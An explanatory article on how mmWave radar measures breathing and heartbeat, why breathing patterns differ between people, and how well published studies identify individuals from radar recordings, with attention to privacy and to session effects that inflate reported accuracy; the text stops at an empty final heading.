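# How radar measurements of breathing can reveal who a person is, and how well that identity can be hidden

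## How radar measures breathing, and what it means to recognise someone

Radar locates objects and tracks their movement by sending out radio waves and measuring the echoes. It is best known for detecting aircraft and ships, but it can also measure breathing, because the echo from a person's chest changes slightly as the chest rises and falls. James C. Lin measured the breathing of a rabbit and of human volunteers this way in 1975, from 30 centimetres away, according to *Human Vital Signs Detection Methods and Potential Using Radars* (Kebe, Gadhafi and colleagues, 2020). Much current work uses millimetre-wave (mmWave) radar, with waves about 4 to 12 millimetres long (roughly 24 to 81 gigahertz, or GHz). These waves pass through clothing and blankets and reflect off skin, so a small radar on a shelf can follow someone's breathing without touching them. This makes radar suitable for patients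 whose skin reacts badly to electrodes, and it is also used in bedrooms to track sleep.

Software can also use the same recordings to identify the person breathing. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (Dobosz, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying people in restricted areas among the technology's uses, and tracking people without their knowledge among its risks. Both depend on how much detail a radar can record from a moving chest.

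### Sorting echoes by distance

The simplest radar transmits a steady signal at one frequency. It detects movement but, as Kebe and colleagues explain, cannot measure distance, so it cannot separate the echoes of two people in a room. Many vital-sign radars therefore vary the frequency, a design called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar.

The transmitter sweeps its frequency steadily upwards in a burst called a chirp, which lasts some tens of microseconds. An echo comes back after a short delay, and by then the transmitter has climbed to a higher frequency. The gap between the outgoing and the returning frequency, called the beat frequency, is proportional to the distance of the object. If the sweep climbs at S hertz per second, c is the speed of light and f is the beat frequency, then the distance is

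distance = c × f / 2S

where the 2 accounts for the journey there and back. Dobosz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a radar above a bed, which swept 70 megahertz every microsecond. For a patient 1.7 metres away, the echo takes about 11 billionths of a second to return, and the beat frequency comes to about 0.8 megahertz.

In a real room, the chest, the chair and the wall behind all send back echoes at once, and each echo adds its own beat frequency to the received signal. A Fourier transform, the standard calculation for splitting a signal into its component frequencies, sorts the echoes by distance into range bins. The whole row of bins is a range profile. Each bin is c / 2B deep, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency sweep, so a 3 GHz sweep gives bins about 5 centimetres deep. *Evaluation of Lateral Radar Positioning for Vital Sign Monitoring*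 describes each bin as a spherical shell around the radar. With a single pair of antennas, all the echoes from one shell add together, so an arm at the same distance as the chest ends up in the chest's bin. Radars with several antennas can also separate echoes by direction.

Software then has to pick the bin that holds the chest. In *Investigation of mmWave Radar Technology For Non-contact Vital Sign Monitoring*, Marty, Pantanella and colleagues (2023) chose the bin with the strongest echo, with volunteers half a metre from the radar. In a furnished room, a wall or a metal lamp may reflect more strongly than a person. In *mmFHE*, Ahmed, Gao and colleagues (2026) first subtract each bin's average over the recording from that bin's signal, which cancels echoes from still objects and leaves those from moving ones.

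### Reading chest movement from phase

Range bins are much too coarse to measure breathing. A chest that moves 5 millimetres normally stays inside a 5-centimetre bin and hardly changes the beat frequency, but it does change the phase. Phase is the position of the returning wave within its cycle, which runs from 0 to 360 degrees and then starts again. *PrivyWave* (2025) gives a formula for the received signal in which distance appears in both the beat frequency, which locates the person, and the phase, which shows fine movement.

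Suppose the chest moves towards the radar by half a wavelength. The round trip shortens by a whole wavelength, and the phase turns through one complete cycle. In general

d = (λ / 4π) × Δφ

where d is the movement of the chest, λ is the wavelength and Δφ is the change of phase in radians (a full cycle is 2π radians).

At 79 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.8 millimetres, 1 millimetre of chest movement shifts the phase by about 189 degrees, more than half a cycle. The same movement shifts it by 58 degrees at 24 GHz and by 12 degrees at the 5 GHz of ordinary Wi-Fi, which researchers also use for sensing. A heartbeat that moves the skin by 0.3 millimetres shifts the phase by about 57 degrees at 79 GHz and less than 4 degrees at 5 GHz.

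These differences matter because every receiver has some noise in its phase measurement. An error of one degree corresponds to 0.005 millimetres of chest movement at 79 GHz, 0.017 at 24 GHz and 0.08 at 5 GHz. Marty and colleagues tested radars of three frequencies on a moving steel plate about the size of an adult chest, covered with gelatine to imitate the body's weaker reflection, and measured the true movement with a laser. When the plate moved 0.3 millimetres, the error was 0.12 millimetres at 24 GHz, 0.03 at 60 GHz and 0.01 at 120 GHz. The radars also had different sweep widths, so wavelength may not explain the whole gap. Sweep width probably explains little of it, because Dobosz and colleagues varied the bandwidth of a 26.5 GHz system and found no significant influence on vital-sign measurement.

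Phase starts again after every cycle, so at 79 GHz a chest that has moved 1.9 millimetres gives the same reading as one that has not moved, and a 10-millimetre breath passes through more than five cycles. Software corrects for this by "unwrapping" the phase. *Scalable Multisubject Vital Sign Monitoring With mmWave FMCW Radar and FPGA Prototyping* (2025) explains that the software compares each reading with the one before and adds or subtracts full cycles wherever the phase has jumped.

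The repair works as long as the chest moves less than a quarter of a wavelength between readings, which is 0.95 millimetres at 79 GHz. Radars typically take a reading every 20 to 50 milliseconds. At 18 breaths a minute, a deep breath that moves the chest 12 millimetres in total moves it at most about 0.6 millimetres in 50 milliseconds, so ordinary breathing stays within the limit. A person who shifts in the chair can easily exceed it, which puts a false step in the curve.

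### The shape of a breath and the breathing rate

A typical adult's chest moves 1 to 12 millimetres with breathing and 0.01 to 0.5 millimetres with the heartbeat, according to Dobosz and colleagues. *Accurate Radar-Based Heartbeat Measurement Using Higher Harmonic Components* (2024) gives narrower ranges of 4 to 12 and 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres. Breathing therefore dominates the radar signal, and the heartbeat contributes much less. In *Breathing Chest Wall Kinematics Assessment through a Single Digital Camera*, Molinaro, Schena and colleagues (2023) used infrared cameras to track reflective markers on the torsos of ten standing men. They found average movements of less than 10 millimetres at the front of the body in quiet breathing, which is broadly consistent with these ranges. Premature infants can move less than 1 millimetre, according to Beltrão, Stutz and colleagues (2022), in *Contactless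 radar-based breathing monitoring of premature infants in the neonatal intensive care*.

An adult breath at rest lasts 3 to 5 seconds. A radar that takes a reading every 20 to 50 milliseconds records about 60 to 250 points per breath, enough to draw its shape. Kobayashi, Tanaka and Sakamoto (2024), in *Individual Identification Using Radar-Measured Respiratory and Heartbeat Features*, placed a 79 GHz radar 1.5 metres from seated volunteers and could distinguish three stages in the resulting curve: exhalation, then a plateau, then inhalation. They describe a person's breathing partly by the share of time each stage takes.

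The curve also shows the depth of each breath. Islam (2022), in *Radar-based remote physiological sensing*, notes that the chest's movement grows in proportion to the volume of air breathed, and reports a correlation of about 0.95 between radar estimates of that volume and measurements from a spirometer, the standard instrument. Beltrão and colleagues recorded periodic breathing, a pattern of short pauses and bursts of breaths, in one infant.

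Software calculates the breathing rate by filtering the curve to the range of plausible breathing frequencies and taking the strongest one. This gives a single number, which doesn't describe the curve's shape. Two people who both breathe 15 times a minute may have quite different curves, since people differ in how they breathe.

Breathing rate is also far easier to measure accurately than the waveform. All three of Marty's radars, including the noisy 24 GHz one, measured the breathing rate of three volunteers with an average error below one breath per minute. For long monitoring in the ward, Beltrão and colleagues chose a calculation that only approximates the waveform but preserves its rate, because the more faithful method is highly sensitive to calibration and interference. A device that measures the rate accurately may therefore still record a poor waveform, so the two have to be tested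 separately.

### The forms of the data, and who holds them

The data take four main forms between the antenna and the person who uses the result, and each conversion usually discards some information. In the set-up of Marty and colleagues, for example, the radar took 128 samples per chirp and sent 100 chirps a second. One minute of measurement therefore produced 768,000 raw samples, which were reduced to 6,000 waveform points and then to one breathing rate.

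| Form | What it contains | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw radar data | All echoes from the room, not yet sorted by distance | The device; a cloud service; researchers |
| Range profile | The echoes in their range bins, with strength and phase | The device; a cloud service; researchers |
| Respiratory waveform | Chest displacement over time | The device; a cloud service; a clinic; researchers |
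| Breathing rate | One number for each stretch of time | The user; a clinic; a cloud service |

Most commercial radars output something like a range profile, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and makers often send the data to a cloud service because the later steps need more computing power than a small device has. Each bin in the profile holds a complex number that gives both strength and phase. A service that needs only the strength, for example to check whether anyone is in the room, therefore also receives the phase and can compute the breathing waveform from it.

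Other products do the early steps at home. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, released in 2021, is a bedside display with a small radar. It processes the raw data on its own chip and sends Google interpreted results, such as how long the user slept and when they were restless, according to Engadget. Google stores the sleep data in the user's account. In a clinic, staff who only want an alarm can work with rates, but a doctor who looks for pauses in breathing needs the waveform. Researchers often want the fullest form of the data and sometimes publish it. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, ran their tests on three public radar datasets.

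Manufacturers and researchers commonly call radar private because it takes no images. Beltrão and colleagues list "privacy preserving" among its intrinsic qualities, and *A systematic review of non-contact medical IoT systems for physiological biomarker monitoring* (Banik, Ghose and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for privacy-sensitive settings. Others dispute the claim because a waveform may identify a person as well as a picture does.

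### What counts as recognising someone

A device can tell people apart without recognising them. The Nest Hub tracks one sleeper in a sleeping area that the user sets in advance. According to Google Research's *Enhanced Sleep Sensing in Nest Hub*, the device attributes a snore to the sleeper if the sound rises and falls with the breathing that the radar measures in that area. Otherwise, the display lists it under "Other sounds". Because this method links a sound to a place in the bed, the device records the wrong person's sleep if a couple swap sides.

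Recognising someone means linking a recording to a person, and some versions of this task are harder than others. Suppose Anna, Ben and their son Carl share a flat, and a radar faces their sofa.

In closed-set identification, the system already has recordings of all three, and its designers assume that whoever sits down is one of them. The software only has to choose the closest match, and a blind guess would be right one time in three. If a neighbour sits on the sofa, the software still identifies them as Anna, Ben or Carl. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments were closed-set, since every test recording came from one of the six volunteers whose other recordings had trained the software.

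Open-set identification does not assume that the sitter is on file. The software can report no match, so its designers must decide how close a match has to be. With a strict threshold, the system rejects Ben on a day when a cold changes his breathing, and with a loose one it mistakes the neighbour for Ben.

Verification checks a claim about who a person is. For example, a medicine dispenser beside the sofa might open only for Ben. The software then compares the sitter with Ben's recordings alone and returns yes or no. Adding a fourth person to the flat doesn't change that comparison, whereas identification gets harder with each new candidate.

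Re-identification means matching an unnamed recording to the person it came from. If the manufacturer stores the family's waveforms under random numbers, someone who has those files and a named recording of Ben, perhaps from a sleep clinic, can compare them and find which files are his.

Recordings are linkable if the manufacturer can tell that the same person sat on the sofa on Tuesday and on Friday, even without knowing the person's name. Linking alone exposes the person's habits, and anyone who later learns the name can attach it to every linked recording. Ahmed and colleagues linked recordings of fifty children by computing how similar they were to each other, without training any software on labelled examples.

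The terms can overlap, because "re-identification" describes what someone achieves, while "closed-set" and "open-set" describe the conditions. Ahmed and colleagues use "re-identification" for a test in which software learned from labelled recordings of twelve people and then sorted further recordings of the same twelve, which is also closed-set identification. A company trying to find one customer among a million unnamed files would have a much harder task, since many people may breathe alike and the customer may not be in the files.

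## Why breathing differs from person to person

Two people sitting in the same kind of chair breathe differently because their brains set different rhythms, their lungs and ribs move differently, and one may be calmer than the other. Some of these differences last for years, which makes it possible to recognize a person by their breathing, but others pass within minutes and make recognition harder.

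### What shapes a breath

A cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem, the preBötzinger complex, generates the basic rhythm of breathing. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps breathing going without conscious effort, even under anaesthesia (Baertsch, Reily and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal Breathing Control*).

Other parts of the brain modify this rhythm. According to *Forebrain control of breathing* (Schottelkotte and Crone, 2022), nerve pathways run from the motor cortex, which controls deliberate movement, to the breathing muscles, bypassing the brainstem's breathing centres. These pathways let a singer time a breath. The amygdala, a region involved in fear, connects directly to the preBötzinger complex. But people tend to keep their waking breathing pattern in deep sleep, when these regions have little influence, so part of the difference between people probably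 lies in the brainstem itself.

The nerve signals then make the diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs, move down and lengthen the chest cavity, while the ribs rise and widen it. *Doppler radar remote sensing of respiratory function* (Ishrak, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compares the breastbone to a pump handle, swinging up and forward, and the ribs to bucket handles, lifting out to the sides. Lungs differ in size and shape, and torso movement varies with the person and the activity. A radar mostly measures movement towards or away from itself, so from the front it captures the breastbone's movement better than the ribs' sideways movement.

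Posture changes the signal too. According to Ishrak and colleagues, the moving surface that faces the radar is largest when a sleeper lies face down and smallest when they lie on their side. Software that estimates breath volume from chest movement therefore needs recalibrating when the sleeper turns over.

### The phases of a breath

Breathing in takes muscular effort. *Physiology of the Respiratory Drive in ICU Patients* describes how the muscles then relax gradually, which at first slows the outgoing air. The rest of the exhalation is passive in a person at rest, and the muscles that push air out contract only when breathing demand is high. There is often a pause before the next breath.

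A phase of breathing is useful for recognition if it differs a lot between people and little within one person. The pause seems especially useful, mainly because of its variability. Noam Sobel, a neurobiologist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, told Ferrari (2025), in *Your breathing pattern is unique like your fingerprint*, that one person might pause for a second after every breath, while another pauses sometimes for one second and sometimes for five. In radar recordings, Ishrak and colleagues point to the turn from breathing in to breathing out and the relative areas under those two parts of the curve.

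### Early studies of individual patterns

Physiologists have studied these differences since at least *Study of the diversity of ventilatory rates in man* (Dejours, Bechtel-Labrousse and colleagues, 1961). In *Evidence for individuality of breathing patterns in resting healthy man* (Shea, Walter and colleagues, 1987), 41 people relaxed with little to see, hear or touch, and did not know that anyone was monitoring their breathing. The researchers recorded each person for five minutes, four times over two days. Breathing varied much more between people than between one person's recordings, and breathing rate was the most reproducible measure.

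Benchetrit, Shea and colleagues (1989), in *Individuality of breathing patterns in adults assessed over time*, recorded 16 adults twice, four to five years apart. They described each breath in two ways. The first combined the time spent breathing in, the time spent breathing out and the volume of air. The second captured only the shape of the airflow curve. They rescaled every breath to the same length and height, then fitted four sine waves with two numbers each, giving eight numbers for the shape. On every measure, people resembled their earlier selves more than they resembled each other, even though some had changed weight or smoking habits or had mild respiratory disease in the meantime. The resemblance was clearest in the two descriptions that combined several measures.

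Shea, Pham Dinh and colleagues (1993), in *Breathing Patterns of Monozygous Twins during Behavioural Tasks*, measured the airflow of eight pairs of identical twins through a face mask while they rested, sat with their eyes closed, looked at a white light and read a newspaper article. Reading raised the amount of air breathed per minute by at least about 0.5 litres but left the shape of the airflow much the same.

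For each pair of conditions, the researchers had two recordings from each of 16 people. For each recording, they ranked the other 31 by similarity. Random ranking would put the same person's other recording 16th on average. The published totals give it an average rank between 1.8 and 4.4 for airflow shape, between 4.3 and 8.1 for timing and volume combined, and between 6 and 14 for single measures such as the length of an inward breath. Airflow shape is therefore a strong clue, but with about fifty breaths per recording, it often did not rank the right person first, even among 16.

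The twins also resembled each other. When the 15 other people were ranked by how closely their airflow shape matched a given person's, that person's twin came on average between 2.6th and 3.9th, where chance would give 8th. One pair, however, breathed very differently except when reading. All the pairs had grown up together, so the study could not separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Genes do seem to affect at least one part of breathing control. In *Hereditary aspects of decreased hypoxic response*, Collins, Scoggin and colleagues found that the response to low oxygen was correlated within identical pairs but not within non-identical ones. Identical twins would probably be among the hardest people for software to tell apart by their breathing.

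### A day of nasal airflow

These studies showed that people have individual breathing patterns, but they did not try to identify one person in a large group. In *Humans have nasal respiratory fingerprints*, Soroka, Ravia and colleagues (2025) identified people in a group of 97 with 96.8% accuracy, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

Sobel's laboratory built a small logger that sat on the back of the neck and connected to a thin tube with a prong in each nostril. It measured each nostril's airflow separately, six times a second, for up to 24 hours. The participants, who were healthy and mostly in their twenties, went about their normal day and logged their activities in a phone app (Petrova, 2026, *Your breathing pattern is as unique as a fingerprint*).

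The 96.8% accuracy came from waking breathing alone. The software compared measures such as the volume of each inhalation, the length of the pauses and the imbalance between the nostrils. No single measure could identify people, and reaching the high accuracy required combining 20 to 100 measures.

More than forty participants wore the logger for a second day, between a few days and 23 months after the first. Software trained on their breathing from the first day could still identify them on the second. Soroka and colleagues rate this identification as at least as good as voice recognition. The retests also address a possible weakness of single-day data, because software tested on the same day could identify people partly by how the tube happened to sit in their noses.

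A day's breathing also reflects what a person does all day, which is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who talks for a living or runs every morning will have a distinctive record for reasons unrelated to their brainstem. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Way You Breathe Is Unique to You, Like a Fingerprint* (2025), the neuroscientists Diego Laplagne and Adriano Tort, who did not take part in the study, noted that breathing patterns are difficult to separate from activities. Soroka told Courthouse News (*Study finds breathing patterns could be the next biometric breakthrough*, 2025) that she had expected the variety of activities to make identification harder. The team checked whether a motion sensor in the logger could also identify people. It could to some extent, but much less accurately than airflow. Body movement is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though talking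 and eating change breathing with little movement of the neck.

Sobel said that breathing might raise privacy concerns, but only with enough data: "Ten minutes is not enough. Twenty-four hours is." A radar recording of a night's sleep or an evening on the sofa falls between those two lengths.

### What breathing discloses about health

The same recordings also contained information about the participants' moods, and their breathing patterns correlated with body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Five minutes of airflow data were enough to tell whether someone was asleep, because sleepers moved less air and switched more between nostrils. So a recording too short to identify a person may still reveal what state they are in.

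The links with mood were weaker. People with higher anxiety scores took slightly shorter inward breaths during sleep, and the pauses in their breathing varied more. Software could partly predict scores on a depression questionnaire from features such as the peak speed of inward breaths while awake. But the participants were typical adults, and most had low scores, so the study does not show that breathing can reveal clinical depression. Comparing dozens of breathing measures with several questionnaires in about a hundred people can also produce some correlations by chance.

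Smaller studies provide some evidence that breathing varies with anxiety and sense of smell. *Relationships between trait and respiratory parameters during quiet breathing in normal subjects* (Kato, Takahashi and Homma, 2017) found that among 16 men at rest, the more anxious breathed faster, with shorter inward and outward breaths. *Humans without a sense of smell breathe differently* (Gorodisky, Honigstein and colleagues) found that 24-hour airflow recordings differed enough to separate people born without a sense of smell from others.

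Radar can detect some illnesses directly. In obstructive sleep apnoea, the airway closes during sleep and the chest and belly move in opposite directions, which produces a recognisable pattern in the radar signal. Ishrak and colleagues list one experiment that classified apnoea with 73% accuracy in four patients, and another that distinguished six breathing patterns, five of them abnormal, with about 95% accuracy in ten people. These groups are too small to show how well the methods would work in a clinic.

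### What disturbs the pattern

Exertion has the clearest effect. Eisele, Wuyam and colleagues (1992), in *Individuality of breathing patterns during hypoxia and exercise*, recorded 11 people at rest and while exercising at half their maximum oxygen consumption, both near sea level and at a simulated altitude of 4,500 metres. Exercise nearly quadrupled the amount of air they breathed at sea level, and their airflow no longer resembled their own resting pattern. Radar also recognises people less reliably after exercise. But people still differed from each other while exercising, and each person's exercise pattern at altitude resembled their own at sea level. Each person seems to have their own way of breathing hard, which software could learn only from recordings of that person during exertion.

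Talking replaces the resting pattern with quick, deep breaths in and slow breaths out that form words. Laughter forces air out in irregular bursts. A frightened person may gasp, hold their breath or breathe too fast. According to Baertsch and colleagues, asthma, pneumonia and other lung diseases can make breathing a conscious, poorly coordinated effort. But the mild respiratory illnesses in Benchetrit's group did not erase the individual patterns.

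People can deliberately change how they breathe, but some of their individual pattern can remain. In *Individuality of breathing during volitional moderate hyperventilation* (Besleaga, Blum and colleagues, 2016), 18 people breathed more air than they needed. When they kept to their own rate, the shape of their airflow still resembled their normal breathing. When they had to take 20 breaths a minute, it no longer did, which suggests that changing the pace disguises a person better than breathing more deeply. In *Effects of Short‐Term Breathwork on Respiration and Cognitive Performance*, some participants kept up the practised pattern for a prolonged time after being told to breathe naturally, while others quickly returned to their own.

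### From airflow to chest movement

Airflow is the speed at which the volume of air in the lungs changes. Chest movement grows roughly in proportion to that volume, so the slope of a radar's chest curve approximates the airflow:

airflow ≈ k × Δd / Δt

where Δd is the chest movement during a short time Δt, and k depends on the person's build and posture. The eight-number description of airflow shape ignores the height of the curve, so software could in principle calculate it from a radar waveform without knowing k. Two things limit this in practice. Taking the slope magnifies any noise in the measurement, and the chest and belly do not always move in proportion to each other.

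Radar also cannot detect which nostril the air passes through, so it misses one kind of measure that Soroka and colleagues used. But it records body movement that a nasal tube cannot, such as how far the chest rises. It also takes 20 to 50 readings a second, compared with the logger's six, so it can record each breath in finer detail.

The larger difference is in the number of breaths. At 3 to 5 seconds each, a day contains roughly 17,000 to 29,000 breaths and a minute only 12 to 20. This matters most for measures of variability, such as how much the pauses differ. If the pauses follow a bell curve and do not depend on each other, the typical relative error in their measured spread is about

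1 / √(2(n − 1))

where n is the number of breaths. That is about 19% for 15 breaths, 6% for 150 and 0.5% for 20,000. Real pauses are less well behaved, and a person who occasionally stops for five seconds may not do so at all in a given minute.

Measures that stabilize quickly, such as breathing rate and the average shape of a breath, should carry over to radar better. The five-minute recordings of 1987 separated people on average, under calm conditions similar to those of most radar experiments. A radar in a bedroom could also collect thousands of breaths every night, though the 96.8% result came from people who were awake. The identification experiments that Ishrak and colleagues list have used short recordings and between 5 and 20 people, and identifying one person in a group that small is much easier than identifying one among 97.

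## How software recognises people from breathing and heartbeat

In one minute, a radar records a dozen or so breaths and about seventy heartbeats. Software that recognises people from such a short recording usually works in two steps. It first reduces the recording to a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as the average breathing rate. A program called a classifier, trained on recordings of known people, then matches the list to a person.

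Early systems used either breathing or the heartbeat. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, *Doppler radar techniques for accurate respiration characterization and subject identification* (Rahman, Lubecke and colleagues, 2018) took features from breathing and identified the person by a vote among the most similar stored recordings. *Cardiac Scan* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2017) measured heartbeats with a pair of radars and reached 98.61% accuracy with 78 people. Later projects took on harder tasks. For example, *Your breath doesn't lie* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) covers checking the identity of several users with one kind of mmWave radar.

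Kobayashi and colleagues combined breathing and heartbeat. They doubted that breathing alone would identify people over long periods, because people can change it at will. They designed their features by hand, so readers can understand what each one measures.

### Turning breaths into 24 numbers

The system starts from the unwrapped phase, which gives the distance between the chest and the radar. This curve rises as the person breathes out, stays nearly level during the pause and falls as they breathe in. The software matches it to an idealised breath, which has two flat stretches joined by two smooth ramps. Four numbers set the timing of this breath. The first, f, is the number of breaths per second. The other three, β₁, β₂ and D, divide up the time within a breath:

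time breathing out = β₁ / 2f

time breathing in = β₂ / 2f

pause after breathing out = D × (1 − (β₁ + β₂) / 2) / f

Any time left over is a short rest with full lungs. For one breath that Kobayashi and colleagues plot, the best match was f = 0.4, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.6 and D = 0.9. These values describe a 2.5-second breath, with about 1.1 seconds breathing out, a 0.56-second pause, 0.75 seconds breathing in and almost no rest with full lungs.

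To find these numbers, the software takes eight seconds of the curve, or about two breaths, and adjusts the idealised breath until the squared differences between the two curves are as small as possible. It then moves along the recording and repeats this. Matching the curves also requires the height of the breath, but the software does not keep it as a feature, so a deep breather and a shallow breather with the same timing get the same four numbers.

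The idealised pause is flat, but real pauses bend slightly. The software fits a parabola to the pause and keeps its curvature. It then has six quantities for each stretch of the recording:

- the breathing rate, f
- the pause setting, D
- the sum β₁ + β₂
- the difference between β₁ and β₂, ignoring its sign
- the sum β₁ + β₂ divided by f, which is twice the number of seconds the chest spends moving in each breath
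- the curvature of the pause

Ignoring the sign of the difference discards information about whether the person takes longer to breathe in or out.

These six quantities vary during the minute, so the software summarises each one with four statistics, for a total of 24 features. The mean gives the typical value, and the standard deviation measures the spread. The skewness measures whether the values lean to one side, and the kurtosis measures whether a few are extreme. These features capture a person's variability only roughly, because a minute contains so few breaths that one unusually long pause can change the skewness and kurtosis a lot.

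### Describing the heartbeat

Measuring the heartbeat requires a different method because breathing masks it. Breathing is not a pure wave, so its signal also contains frequencies at multiples of the breathing rate, called harmonics. Someone who breathes 15 times a minute produces harmonics at 30, 45, 60 and 75 cycles a minute, and the last two fall in the range of a normal resting pulse.

The heartbeat has harmonics too, and they stand out better at higher frequencies, where breathing is weak. To emphasise them, the software differentiates the radar signal twice, calculating how fast its rate of change is changing. This multiplies each component by the square of its frequency, so a component at 5 cycles per second is amplified 400 times as much as one at 0.25, the rate of slow breathing.

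The remaining steps come from speech recognition, where engineers use them to summarise the sound of a voice:

1. The software cuts the signal into two-second windows, each long enough to hold at least one heartbeat, and calculates how strong each frequency is.
2. It adds up the strengths in 64 overlapping frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. It does this separately for positive and negative frequencies, which roughly correspond to movement towards and away from the radar.
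3. It takes the logarithm of each total, so that strong bands do not swamp weak ones.
4. It describes the resulting profile as a sum of cosine waves and keeps the 24 broadest waves on each side. These capture the overall outline of the profile and leave out the fine ripples.

The result is 48 numbers, which Kobayashi and colleagues call heartbeat features. The name is slightly misleading, because no step isolates the heartbeat and the features describe all movement in the chest's range bin, with an emphasis on fast movement. They may also reflect the strength of the echo, which depends on a person's build and position.

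### Choosing a name

Kobayashi and colleagues tried three classifiers, including a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours. A support vector machine treats each recording as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. For each person, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between that person's points and everyone else's, so six people require six boundaries. The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the stored recordings most similar to the new one and picks the person who appears most often among them. With all 72 features, it worked best using 28 neighbours.

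The third classifier was a small neural network, made of layers of simple units that each calculate a weighted sum of their inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the right names. With two layers of 15 units, the network had about 1,400 adjustable weights but only 270 recordings to learn from.

### Six people over five days

The six participants were 22 to 26 years old and sat 1.5 metres from the radar. On each of five days, the researchers made five one-minute recordings of each person in the morning and five in the afternoon, 300 in total.

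The researchers tested the software on recordings from one morning or afternoon at a time, after training it on the other nine half-days. The training data usually included the other half of the same day. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Breathing alone | about 80% |
| Heartbeat alone (support vector machine) | 93.33% |
| Breathing and heartbeat (support vector machine) | 96.33% |

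Breathing alone identified people nearly five times as accurately as guessing. Adding it to the heartbeat features reduced the errors from 20 to 11 in 300 recordings. That difference is small, and the recordings came from only six people, so the gain might differ in another group. The researchers also chose the classifiers' settings by trying many combinations and don't mention using separate recordings to do so, which may have raised the accuracies slightly.

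With all the features, the support vector machine identified participant 6 perfectly and did worst on participant 3. In the breathing data alone, participant 6's recordings formed two separate groups, one of which overlapped with other people's. One person can evidently have more than one resting pattern, so a system that learned only one of them could fail to recognise that person on another day.

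The researchers also cut the recordings into five-second pieces and tested only the heartbeat features on them, since five seconds may include just one breath. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 93.33% to 85.64%.

When the researchers added artificial noise until the signal was only ten times as strong as the noise, average accuracy fell from 91.22% to 78.33% using the heartbeat, but only from 81.67% to 80.56% using breathing. The support vector machine still reached 88.67% on the noisy data when it used both signals. The heartbeat identifies people better at 1.5 metres with a good radar, but breathing may be at least as useful with a cheaper radar or across a large room.

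### Nine months later

Nine months after the original recordings, the researchers measured participants 3 and 4 again under eight changed conditions, measuring each person five times per condition. They did not retrain the software, which still had to choose among all six people. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for each condition.

| Change from the original set-up | Breathing and heartbeat | Heartbeat alone |
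|---|---|---|
| 1 metre from the radar instead of 1.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 metres from the radar | 10 | 9 |
| Radar 0.8 metres above the floor instead of 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| Radar 1 metre above the floor | 10 | 9 |
| Person turned 45 degrees away | 7 | 7 |
| Person turned 90 degrees away | 5 | 5 |
| Person's back against a wall | 7 | 7 |
| After running up eight flights of stairs | 2 | 4 |

Across the four changes of distance and height, the software identified the person correctly 37 times out of 40 using the combined features, and 30 times using breathing alone. Both people therefore remained recognisable after nine months. The researchers did not repeat the original set-up, so any drop in accuracy could be due to the new condition, the passage of time, or both.

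Moving the radar closer made identification from breathing less accurate, and affected identification from heartbeat less. At 1 metre, breathing alone identified the person in only five out of ten recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the radar's main reflection came from a different part of the body at this distance, which changed the shape of the breathing curve.

Turning away from the radar had a larger effect. At 90 degrees, the echo probably came from the shoulder or arm, which moves less than the front of the chest. The software identified five out of ten recordings correctly, but only because it labelled every recording as participant 3, so it could no longer tell the two people apart. Using breathing alone, it was right one time in ten.

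The software was least accurate after exercise. Using both breathing and heartbeat, it identified people correctly two times in ten, about as often as random guessing among six people. The participants were sweating and out of breath, and their heart and breathing rates were well above any in the training data. Training on recordings made after exercise might restore some of the accuracy.

These failures limit how well a radar beside a sofa could identify someone from a minute of data if they have just come home or are lying on their side. They offer less protection over a whole evening, because a system could wait until the person sits still and faces the radar, and discard the other data. Everyone in these tests also knew about the radar, and Kobayashi and colleagues say that tests are still needed on people who are unaware of it and behave naturally.

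### Why thirty people were easier than six

Kobayashi and colleagues also report 99.39% accuracy on a public dataset of 30 people. This looks better than the result for six people, even though random guessing among 30 would be right only 3.3% of the time. But the tests differed in two important ways.

The 99.39% result comes from heartbeat features alone, taken from five-second segments, so it is not evidence that breathing can identify 30 people.

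The second is that each person's data came from a single day. *Sex and age estimation from cardiac signals captured via radar*, which appears to use the same dataset, describes one resting recording of about ten minutes per person, made at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. Kobayashi and colleagues cut these recordings into 3,795 pieces and divided them into five groups, each of which served once as the test set. Most test pieces were therefore recorded within seconds of a piece in the training data.

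The two pieces, coming from the same sitting, would share much more than the person's heartbeat. The person was lying in the same position, the radar was pointing at the same spot on the chest, and the equipment had the same noise. A classifier can use any of these similarities, called session effects, to match the pieces. This can make a recogniser look far more accurate than it would be on another day.

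The two experiments give a rough idea of the size of session effects. Both used five-second pieces, heartbeat features and the same type of classifier. The error rate was 14.4% for six people recorded over five days and 0.6% for 30 people recorded in one session, although a larger group should be harder to tell apart. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to day-to-day changes in the participants' bodies and partly to posture, since people on a bed move less than people in a chair. The radars also ran at different frequencies, 24 and 79 GHz, so the lower error rate can't be attributed to session effects alone.

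In data collected over five days, a minute of data worked much better than five seconds. In the single-day dataset, five seconds did slightly better than a minute, with 99.39% against 98.69%. Longer recordings help to average out changes in a person's signal, and one sitting contains few such changes.

The same problem makes studies hard to compare. Kobayashi and colleagues list earlier results of 94.4% for 5 people, 88.9% for 30, 96.0% for 37 and 98.6% for 78. If the tests were equally hard, accuracy should fall as groups grow, but these figures show no such trend. Differences in recording conditions and in how researchers divided the data probably affect the results more than the number of people does. The 98.61% accuracy reported in *Cardiac Scan* therefore does not show that recognising 78 people is easier than recognising six, or that the method would work as well in a home.

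### Identity in the strength of the echo

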